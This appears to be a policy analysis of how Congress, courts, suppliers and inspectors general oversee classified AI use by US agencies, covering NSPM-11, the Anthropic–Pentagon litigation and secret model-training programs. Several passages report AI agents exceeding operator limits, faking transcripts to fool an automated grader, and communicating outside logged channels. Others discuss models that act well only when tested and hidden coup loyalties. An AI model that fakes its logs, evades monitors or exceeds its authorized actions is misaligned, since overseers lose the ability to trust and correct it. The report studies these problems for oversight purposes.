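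The NSA has helped write advice on such incidents for other organizations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits set by their operator. It advises organizations to preserve evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test agents, though it "may also apply to deployers". The NSA could follow most of it when using agents abroad, but it will not coordinate with affected parties that it has hacked, such as a foreign ministry.

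NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions and attacks by adversaries, but none of the instructions in its public text uses the term. The classified annex or the governance policy may use it.

### The case for logs

There is a good argument that AI will make secret agencies easier to oversee. People forget conversations, give oral briefings and burn tapes. The operator of an AI agent can automatically record every command it issues, the data behind the command and the version of the model. Software can also block forbidden actions and apply a rule the same way every time. Rozenshtein suggested that a lawyer might prefer an AI system to a human officer because nobody knows what the officer is thinking and one can train the system much more directly.

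AI can help inspectors read the records, too. Wijk and colleagues found that their investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without it, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. A congressional committee with a few technical staff could in principle search a year of an agency's cyber operations for every file that an AI agent changed, which no committee could have done for a year of operations carried out by humans.

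Uniform rules are hard to achieve. In an experiment Deeks describes, Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software to enforce a speed limit. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving. Programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket and whether rain mattered. An agency's software would contain many more such decisions, and a mistaken one would affect every case, but an inspector who found the mistake could correct all the cases together.

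Logs help overseers only if they are complete, the agency preserves them, and people outside the operation can read them. The OpenAI investigation had problems with all three.

- **Complete.** The agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes. The ones the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Some agents had also communicated in places the main records did not cover.
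- **Preserved.** Resets of the agents' virtual computers had erased parts of many transcripts. Intelligence agencies have the further problem that privacy rules may require them to delete information about Americans, including information that appears in a log.
- **Open to outsiders.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. The researchers pointed out gaps, and the company later provided a broader set, which led them to revise their report substantially. An inspector who received only an agency's first selection might never know what was missing.

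The AI that searches the logs can also mislead people. The researchers' AI assistants missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to protect other agents, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. An inspector general who uses an agency's own model to check the agency would face the same difficulty.

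On balance, AI should make operations that leave no record less common. Whether it makes the important records harder to lose depends on rules the government hasn't published. Hoefer notes that the October guidance asks for tamper-resistant logs and enough evidence to reconstruct what agents did. If the governance policy under NSPM-11 made both mandatory for intelligence agencies and gave inspectors general direct access, that would be the strongest reason to revise this forecast.

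### What would confirm or refute the forecast?

Much of the best evidence will be secret, but the signs below could reach the public through committee reports, court opinions, inspectors general or the press.

| Failure | Forecast with AI | Confidence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth beyond the approval | Much more likely | Fairly high | An inspector general finds agents doing things no approval mentioned, or approvals so broad that they permit almost anything | Approvals list permitted actions, and audits find that agents kept to them |
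| Late notice | More likely | Fairly high | A committee complains that it learned of an AI campaign after it had ended | Committees confirm that they heard before agents gained new powers |
| Misleading briefings | More honest mistakes, perhaps fewer lies | Moderate | Agencies correct earlier statements to Congress or the surveillance court about how a model works | Independent tests match what officials said |
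| Choice of label | Somewhat more likely | Moderate | The two sets of committees dispute who should have heard about an AI "test" or "tool" | Congress or the agencies apply one reporting rule to both |
| Narrow notice | About as common, but more harmful | Low on frequency, high on harm | Members say they received AI briefings without technical staff | Cleared AI specialists attend the most restricted briefings |
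| Lost records | Less likely overall | Low | Inspectors general use complete logs to reconstruct an incident | Investigators find logs that someone altered, deleted or never kept |

If there are no public complaints, the agencies could be careful, or nobody outside may have noticed anything. A steady flow of small, self-reported AI errors, like the compliance problems the NSA has reported to the surveillance court, would be a better sign because it would probably mean that an agency has working monitors. If an agency reports no errors for several years, it probably doesn't have them.

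### Where history is a poor guide

The known failures of covert-action oversight mostly involved people who wanted to do something and expected Congress to object. AI gives such people better tools but doesn't obviously make them more common. Those failures are weak evidence about accidents, in which an AI agent does something no official wanted. The NSA's trouble with its own surveillance software is a closer comparison, and in that case the agency and the government themselves reported many problems to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

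The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fewer people means fewer disclosures. No public data show that AI has reduced the number of people on secret operations. A cyber unit might keep the same staff and run ten times as many operations. It would then have the same number of potential witnesses, but each would know less about any one operation.

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they will do it, because it involved an experimental model and a test that included impossible tasks. An agency that uses a released model to translate intercepted calls has little reason to expect anything similar. The comparison is closer for a unit that gives agents a hard target, plenty of computing power and permission to break into computer systems. Full investigations may eventually show how far the findings apply to other cases, but METR estimates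 that a thorough one could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's systems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agency using AI in secret would have to grant the same access before anyone could say whether its agents behave better.

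## Can the companies that supply the models act as a check?

Suppliers can act as a check, but so far they have been a weak one. An AI company can refuse to sell to an agency, write conditions into the contract, and complain in public if the government won't accept them. But once its model runs on a classified network, the company may have no way to see what the agency does with it. When Anthropic insisted on two conditions in 2026, the Pentagon tried to shut it out of defense work.

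### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of how the agencies and the company came into conflict, and it sets out many facts that neither side disputed.

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the department didn't object. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

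That fall the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The point about surveillance law matters most for intelligence agencies, because searching purchased location records might be legal but still come close to what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

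In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on its use by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

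Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and signed a formal designation on March 3. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

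The government based the designation on laws about sabotage. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress passed one of them with a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecommunications firms in mind, and the government had never publicly used it to designate a company before.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March, the district court in California temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result,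 contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported.

On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but backed away from this when the evidence showed that the company had no access to deployed models. Officials were left arguing that they couldn't trust Anthropic because it could secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it.

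That worry is reasonable, because testing cannot reveal everything a model might do. At a hearing in the Washington case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. Judge Karen Henderson, who sat with Rao, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

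The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the statute (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained that the decision broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

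As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, a supplier that objects in public risks losing its defense business and then losing in court.

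### What a supplier can see

Anthropic makes special versions of its models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. They differ from the commercial versions in ways that leave the company with much less control:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Classified material | May refuse to work with it | Trained to handle it |
| Automatic safeguards | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
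| Permitted uses | Standard policy, with more restrictions | Include foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

Once Claude Gov is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the risk scores, and it cannot change the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore has only the customer's promise to follow the usage policy. If analysts used Claude to search through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic could not tell from its own systems.

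Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a legal interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the Pentagon, which had good reason to challenge the evidence, did not rebut it.

The looser policy would also allow some secret operations. If the terms for Mythos resemble those for Claude Gov, the NSA could use it to break into foreign networks without violating those terms.

A supplier may still learn from other companies how its model is being used. An Anthropic executive asked another defense contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but the Pentagon still cited the executive's question as one of its reasons for calling the company a risk. That gives other suppliers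 a reason not to ask.

The Anthropic engineers who reportedly work inside the NSA probably know far more, but classification limits whom they can tell. An engineer who saw the agency break its contract might be able to tell a company lawyer with a clearance, unless the lawyer wasn't on the NSA's access list for the program. Amodei could also have a clearance and still not be told. The engineer might do better to approach an inspector general or an intelligence committee, depending on which disclosures whistleblower law protects.

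### What the other companies accepted

After its talks with Anthropic failed, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). The full contracts do not appear to be public. Hegseth's January order implies that they allow any lawful use, and he told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

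OpenAI and the department also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was criticizing a rival that had announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Software that blocks some requests could restrain an agency better than a contractual promise. How much better depends on whether the company can maintain the software and see what it blocks. If only the government sees the results, as with Claude Gov's risk scores, the company still wouldn't know what the agency was trying to do.

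### How NSPM-11 weakens suppliers

NSPM-11, which came three months after the designation, requires that suppliers be unable to disable a system without the government's approval. There is a good case for this rule, because soldiers could die if a system stopped working during a battle, and a hacker who broke into the supplier might also be able to disable it. The rule also changes little for Anthropic on classified networks, where the company already had no way to disable a system.

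A supplier's power to withdraw its model matters more when an agency depends on systems that the supplier controls. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, which showed that Anthropic could cut off access there. The White House's order on foreign users had caused the loss, so this was not a case of a supplier restraining an agency. But it shows that withdrawal would be a crude remedy, because disabling a model to stop one illegal program would also take it away from analysts using it to protect government networks.

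The clause on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies adds little legal power, because the government could already cancel most contracts for its own convenience. The main effect is that agencies now need an exception to keep such a supplier. The memorandum doesn't specify how many disputes make a pattern, or whether refusing a term during negotiations counts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

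Agencies also had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Nguyen sees this as protection against dependence on one company. It also means a company that withdraws on principle may only delay the agency until a competitor's model is ready. Horowitz questions what the United States gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

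An executive order issued on November 20, 2026, could matter more for oversight than either clause. According to Crowell & Moring, the order requires federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials decide are protected by executive privilege. If the Senate intelligence committee asked Anthropic what its engineers were doing at the NSA, Anthropic would have to notify the White House immediately, and the White House could tell it to withhold its emails with the NSA.

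### Should a company have this power?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. He has a point, because voters can't elect or remove a company's executives and often can't read its contract. Another company might also set limits for worse reasons, such as protecting its sales abroad.

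One of Anthropic's proposals came close to a veto. According to Michael, its leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander in a crisis could reasonably object to that. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving operations.

The objection is much weaker against a company that declines to sell its product for certain purposes. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, those limits would start to act as a veto, but Congress could then decide by law which uses to allow.

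Defenders of a role for suppliers can argue that suppliers may be the only outsiders who know much about the models an agency uses. A supplier knows what its model does badly, which safeguards the customer wanted removed, and whether it has built a special version. Suppliers mostly don't know about operations, judging by how little Anthropic could see. Hegseth's policy on lawful use was public, but the public learned what it meant for surveillance and autonomous weapons largely because Anthropic argued about it openly. The lawsuits then put months of private emails into the court record.

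Such openness is expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the canceled contract was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic could probably survive such a loss. Curry reports that it expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter alone. A smaller company that depended on defense contracts might have given in.

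Even Anthropic wanted to keep the government as a customer. It dropped most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the last two, and later gave national security agencies free help using Mythos to secure critical software. A company trying to repair its relations with the government has less reason to look for abuses, though this doesn't mean it would ignore one.

### Banned by the Pentagon, used by the NSA

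The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by April, a month after the Secretary it answers to labeled Anthropic a risk. The California court noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable danger.

The department had given its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which might have allowed the NSA to keep using them until early September. That would explain the continued use of an old model better than the adoption of a new one. The NSA may also have received an unannounced exemption. Either way, the public ban did not reliably show what a secret agency within the same department was doing.

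Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans matters more at the NSA than almost anywhere else in the government, but the agency's terms for using Mythos do not appear to be public. If the NSA accepted the limit, the Pentagon made an exception to its own rule for its largest spy agency. If Anthropic dropped the limit, the public heard about the company's refusal in February but not about its later concession.

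## What if the model itself is built inside a classified program?

An agency that trained its own frontier model would have no supplier to argue with. Covert-action law would barely apply to the project, since it governs attempts to influence other countries. Congress would learn about the project mainly because statutes on secret programs and their budgets require notice, in some cases to very few members.

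### Why training probably needs no finding

To train a model, engineers adjust it repeatedly until it performs well. If the NSA did this in a data center in Utah, the work would change nothing in any foreign country, so it would not be a covert action. This would probably be true even if the agency planned to use the model for covert action later. The CIA can likewise design a new camera without a finding.

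The president would have to sign a finding if American officers secretly corrupted a Chinese laboratory's training data to slow it down, because they would be trying to influence conditions abroad. Copying the laboratory's data for American use would be ordinary intelligence collection, which does not require a finding.

The finished model could also help build its successor, as models at the leading companies already do. An agency could build several generations this way before it proposed an operation that needed a finding. The president would then tell Congress about the operation, but would not have to explain how the agency had trained the model.

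### Who must hear that the program exists

The Defense Department puts its most secret work into special access programs. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119* forbids the department to start one until it has notified Congress's defense committees and waited 30 days. It also provides for yearly reports with a brief description of each program, its milestones and its cost, although an editorial note lists these reports for termination at the end of 2021.

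The Secretary of Defense can keep information out of the reports this law requires if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Programs handled this way are called "waived." Counting the two defense subcommittees, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress would get the details.

The waiver doesn't remove the requirement to give notice before a program starts, but the statute doesn't specify what that notice must contain. A full committee might therefore learn little more than a code name, while its two leaders are told that the program is training AI agents to break into networks.

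Intelligence agencies have an equivalent called controlled access programs. Section 501A of the National Security Act, codified as *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, requires an agency to notify the intelligence committees, the Appropriations committees and the four party leaders before it creates a program or a compartment within one. For programs created since December 2024, the agency can't spend intelligence money until it has given that notice. The Director of National Intelligence must also brief the same people at least twice a year. The section includes neither a waiting period nor a waiver.

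Section 501A also restricts moving a capability out of a controlled access program. If the NSA trained a model inside one and wanted to transfer it to a military program, it would first have to notify Congress, except in an urgent counterintelligence case or when a reorganization would otherwise interrupt access. This could make the AI exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered more visible to Congress. But if the NSA shared only the model's outputs, its lawyers might argue that the capability never left the program.

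Other departments follow 50 U.S.C. § 3348, which requires them to notify the party leaders, the committees that oversee and fund the department, and the two government oversight committees. A department that leaves sensitive details out of a report must still give those details to all of these leaders and committees.

A 2022 law in the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, covers the remaining programs, including those set up at the president's direction. It requires notice only to the four party leaders in Congress.

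| Where the government builds the model | Who in Congress must hear first | Delay before starting | Can officials give the details to fewer members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department special access program | Defense committees | 30 days | Yes, to committee leaders |
| Intelligence agency controlled access program | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, four party leaders | No fixed period, but no spending before notice | The statute has no waiver |
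| Most other departments | Party leaders, the department's own committees, two oversight committees | 30 days | No |
| The White House or a new body outside the other rules | Four party leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | The law already limits notice to four |

These rules apply because of the extra limits on access, regardless of the project's importance. An agency that trained a model on an ordinary Top Secret network would owe none of these notices, though an intelligence agency would still have its general duty to report significant activities.

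Inspectors general can investigate secret programs, but none of these statutes requires an agency to tell its inspector general that it has started one. The CIA director can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power.

### Money voted without knowing its purpose

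The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion by the end of the Second World War. The Army hid the money under general headings such as "expediting production". In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in the war effort, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him not to investigate it, and Truman complied. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb about two weeks after he became president in April 1945.

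By 1944 the atomic bomb project cost too much to hide from all of Congress. Stimson and his colleagues told three House leaders in February and four senators in June, and these seven helped get the funding approved. Some House members visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the next year, after one of them threatened to question the spending in public. Nearly everyone else in Congress voted to fund the project without knowing about it.

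Today the executive branch would have to notify someone in Congress before a restricted program started, whereas Stimson briefed the leaders well over a year after the Army had begun spending. The committees also have permanent staff with clearances. Under section 504 of the National Security Act, an intelligence agency can generally spend money on an intelligence activity only if it identified the activity in a budget request and Congress specifically authorized it. Exceptions include a reserve fund that lets the CIA respond to unexpected needs.

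Most members of Congress would probably still vote without knowing the purpose. Congress puts the details of intelligence spending in a classified annex, where a training project might look like one computing program among many. If the president set up the project outside the departments, the law would require notice to four members, fewer than Stimson told in 1944.

The size of a classified AI project might reveal it. The government publishes the yearly total for the National Intelligence Program, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, so another $20 billion for chips and electricity would stand out. But the project would need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 at its peak and built whole towns, and from outside, its data center would look much like the commercial ones now being built around the country.

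### What NSPM-11 sets in motion

NSPM-11 orders several steps that would help the government train a frontier model, though it does not order the training itself. Officials had until September 3, 2026, to plan how every part of the national security enterprise would get enough computing power. According to the White House, the plan should include advanced AI computing facilities with high security and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. These facilities could run or customize a company's model, or train a new one.

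The memorandum also directs the Energy Department to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in scientific research. The department's national laboratories already have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and their staff are used to classified work.

Agencies had until October 3 to start the exchanges of data and models, which must be accessible from several separate secure networks. The exchanges could spare each agency from building its own model. They could also make it harder to establish who is responsible for a model if the NSA customized it, Energy Department staff retrained it and a military command used it.

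NSPM-11 lets agencies build their own AI in some cases, but it doesn't distinguish between a small program that sorts satellite pictures and a model more capable than any on the market. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the public that such a model exists.

### Would a government project keep the model safe?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI companies' security was so weak that China could steal their trained models and the research ideas behind them. He expected the government to take charge before anyone built AI far more capable than people. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first.

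Concern about theft has become common in Washington. An April 2025 investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI found the leading laboratories "perilously vulnerable" to Chinese theft, according to the legislative news site Legis1. At a House intelligence committee hearing in July 2026, the former White House adviser Frank Cilluffo said that a Chinese spy service today would be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, Trump's first-term national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no witness calling for a government project.

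The government can protect a model without owning it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help vetting staff, joint exercises that attack the companies' systems to find weaknesses, and better security for data centers. A classified project could go further, for example by requiring every engineer to hold a clearance, but it might lose good researchers who can't get one or don't want one.

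The Manhattan Project is awkward evidence for the advocates. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Stalin's spies knew far more about the project than most of Congress did. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

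Others want public control for reasons unrelated to intelligence work. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". This argument for public ownership doesn't require a classified program, since the government could own the companies and still hold open hearings and publish test results. Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and considers demands for it a familiar reaction to every major new technology.

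### Could a secret project help someone seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from those who worry most about theft. Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep the government running, so enough refusals could stop the attempt. If AI systems can do this work, a leader may no longer need those people.

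The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could commission AI systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires. A few insiders could train a model with a secret loyalty that ordinary tests miss, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helps train. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

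A general who receives an AI system from a classified program may have no way to find out whose orders it would follow in a crisis. Secrecy would also mean that fewer engineers see the training data, so fewer could notice something odd in it. If the public didn't know the model existed, courts and opposition parties would have no reason to prepare for what it could do.

The law on special access and controlled access programs would not reliably reveal this. Committees hear about a program's cost, milestones and results, but the statutes do not require anyone to show the committees the instructions the model follows or the tests it has passed. The rule on findings covers attempts to influence conditions abroad, so it would not help much against a coup at home. A coup would be a serious crime under other laws, but somebody would have to detect it in time.

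The least certain step is the claim that AI could replace so many people. AI agents can already do a good deal of office work and hacking, but a government also needs people or machines that can hold buildings and make arrests. A secret loyalty would also have to survive every later change to the model, and the insiders might be wrong about what they had trained. Still, an attempt would only need to replace enough of the people who would otherwise have refused.

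The paper also warns that the same thing could happen in a company. A company's chief executive has no constitutional duties, no inspector general and no voters to face. The government has all three, but it also commands the armed forces, so it could move more easily from controlling the model to controlling the country. A private executive who tried to take control of the country would have to overcome the government first.

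The authors recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions so that they can check each other. Sharing conflicts with the advice to keep a model away from spies, because each extra copy could be stolen. Audits conflict with it much less, because a thief needs the trained model or the method for making it, and gains little from learning that the model exists, what rules it follows or who checks it. The government could therefore strictly limit who can copy the model and still let far more people inspect the project.

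### Who would hear about a dangerous result?

Outside evaluators now work inside two leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six people from METR have access similar to that of employees. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed set of questions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

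Suppose a new model learns to recognize safety tests and behaves well only when it detects one. If METR's staff found this at Anthropic, they could publish the finding, perhaps without some technical details. Other developers could then look for the same problem in their own models, and lawmakers could ask whether anyone should release the model.

In a classified program, testers who found a problem with the model would tell their manager, whose budget might depend on the model's success. Officials might not report the problem to the intelligence committees as a failure, because they could sincerely consider the test a success for catching it before anyone used the model. The problem might come up in a twice-yearly briefing on a controlled access program. Those briefings must cover the program's activity and how it has met its requirements, so officials could describe the problem in one reassuring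 sentence. The public and other developers would not hear about it.

People working on the program could still go to Congress. Many would probably be contractors, and the U.S. Code requires secrecy agreements for contractors in intelligence work to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. But an engineer would have to decide that the result was serious enough to risk a career over, and find a member of Congress or a congressional aide with the right clearance.

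The comparison makes the companies look somewhat more accountable than they are. They chose and invited their evaluators, and a company under financial pressure might invite fewer next time. Evaluators without clearances can't examine a version trained for classified work, such as Claude Gov. And a congressional committee that did learn of a dangerous result could demand documents or cut off the program's money, whereas METR can only publish. But the government is free to clear METR's staff, or similar experts, and place them inside its own project, though the law doesn't require it.

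### Does it matter which department builds it?

The Energy Department is the obvious civilian host for such a project, because it has the computers, laboratories and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. The part of the department that ran the project would then determine which members of Congress heard about it.

If the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, ran the project, it would report to the defense committees under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. The U.S. Congress' *National Security Act of 1947* (1947) places the Energy Department's intelligence office in the intelligence community, so a project there would follow the rules for controlled access programs. A special access program elsewhere in the department would require notice to the energy committees, the government oversight committees, and the party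 leaders. More members would hear about it than under either of the other arrangements.

The president could change which congressional committees are entitled to notice without moving the program. The National Security Act lets the president designate additional parts of any department as members of the intelligence community. If the president designated a laboratory office that was training a model, the energy committees could lose their right to notice, and the intelligence committees would gain one.

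A military or intelligence host would have advantages too. The defense and intelligence committees handle secret programs every week, while most members of the energy committees rarely do. Testers in a Defense Department project would also be close to the people who would use the model, so they would have a better idea of what could go wrong in an operation. But they would be under the command of officials who were waiting for the model.

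The Energy Department also has a precedent for outside review that the other hosts lack. In 1988, after years of safety problems at nuclear weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's experts don't work for the department, but they have clearances and can inspect its weapons sites. The board can't shut a plant down, but it publishes most of its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject them. It covers only nuclear facilities, so Congress would have to create a similar body to review a site where the department trained an AI model.

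## Can the overseers check AI, and would the proposed reforms help?

Until Congress creates an outside body to inspect classified AI, the work falls mainly to two small committees, inspectors general whom the president can fire, and employees willing to risk their careers. Few of these people are likely to know much about frontier models. Most of the proposed reforms would give Congress more information about AI, but fewer would help anyone check whether it is right.

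### Two committees and $81.9 billion

The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee has 17 members and a few dozen staff. Even with 50 staff, each would have to cover more than $1.6 billion of spending and also help oversee covert action, surveillance and nominations.

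The committees can't always trace intelligence spending. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the House committee complains in its bill for 2027 that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents that agencies send to Congress. Agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has earned a clean audit. Staff who can't trace spending to a program would also struggle to spot an AI project that nobody had told them about.

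Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Senate intelligence committee has used a group of outside technical advisers since 1997, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) now has a science and technology team. But a senator in a Gang of Eight briefing on AI agents would normally have no engineer in the room.

Party disputes can also stop a committee from discussing what it knows. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed two amendments to the secret part of the Senate bill because some intelligence activities worried him. The Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden wrote that Cotton and the majority would not even let him discuss the activities, and that he could not recall a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. Outsiders cannot judge how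 serious the activities were or whether they involved AI.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about what it calls an assault on the intelligence community. The new majorities can choose witnesses, hire staff and issue subpoenas, and they would probably have allowed Wyden's amendments. But President Trump will still decide who hears about a finding, and he can veto new reporting laws.

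### Inspectors general, the privacy board and the GAO

In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense, State and Energy departments, though not the CIA's. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal, but she did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could have given notice and fired them again.

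An inspector general who wants to investigate an AI program that the White House favors has little job security. Some awkward reports still come out, though. The Pentagon inspector general's office published its findings on Hegseth's use of Signal less than a year after Trump fired its leader.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Its members can read classified files, and it has published detailed reports. One, from 2014, found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer open new investigations. A district judge ruled two of the removals illegal, but an appeals court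 suspended the ruling.

Edward Felten, one of the members Trump removed, is a computer scientist, which is rare among intelligence overseers. But even with every seat filled, the board would probably have no role in the operation against the foreign ministry, because its mandate covers counterterrorism.

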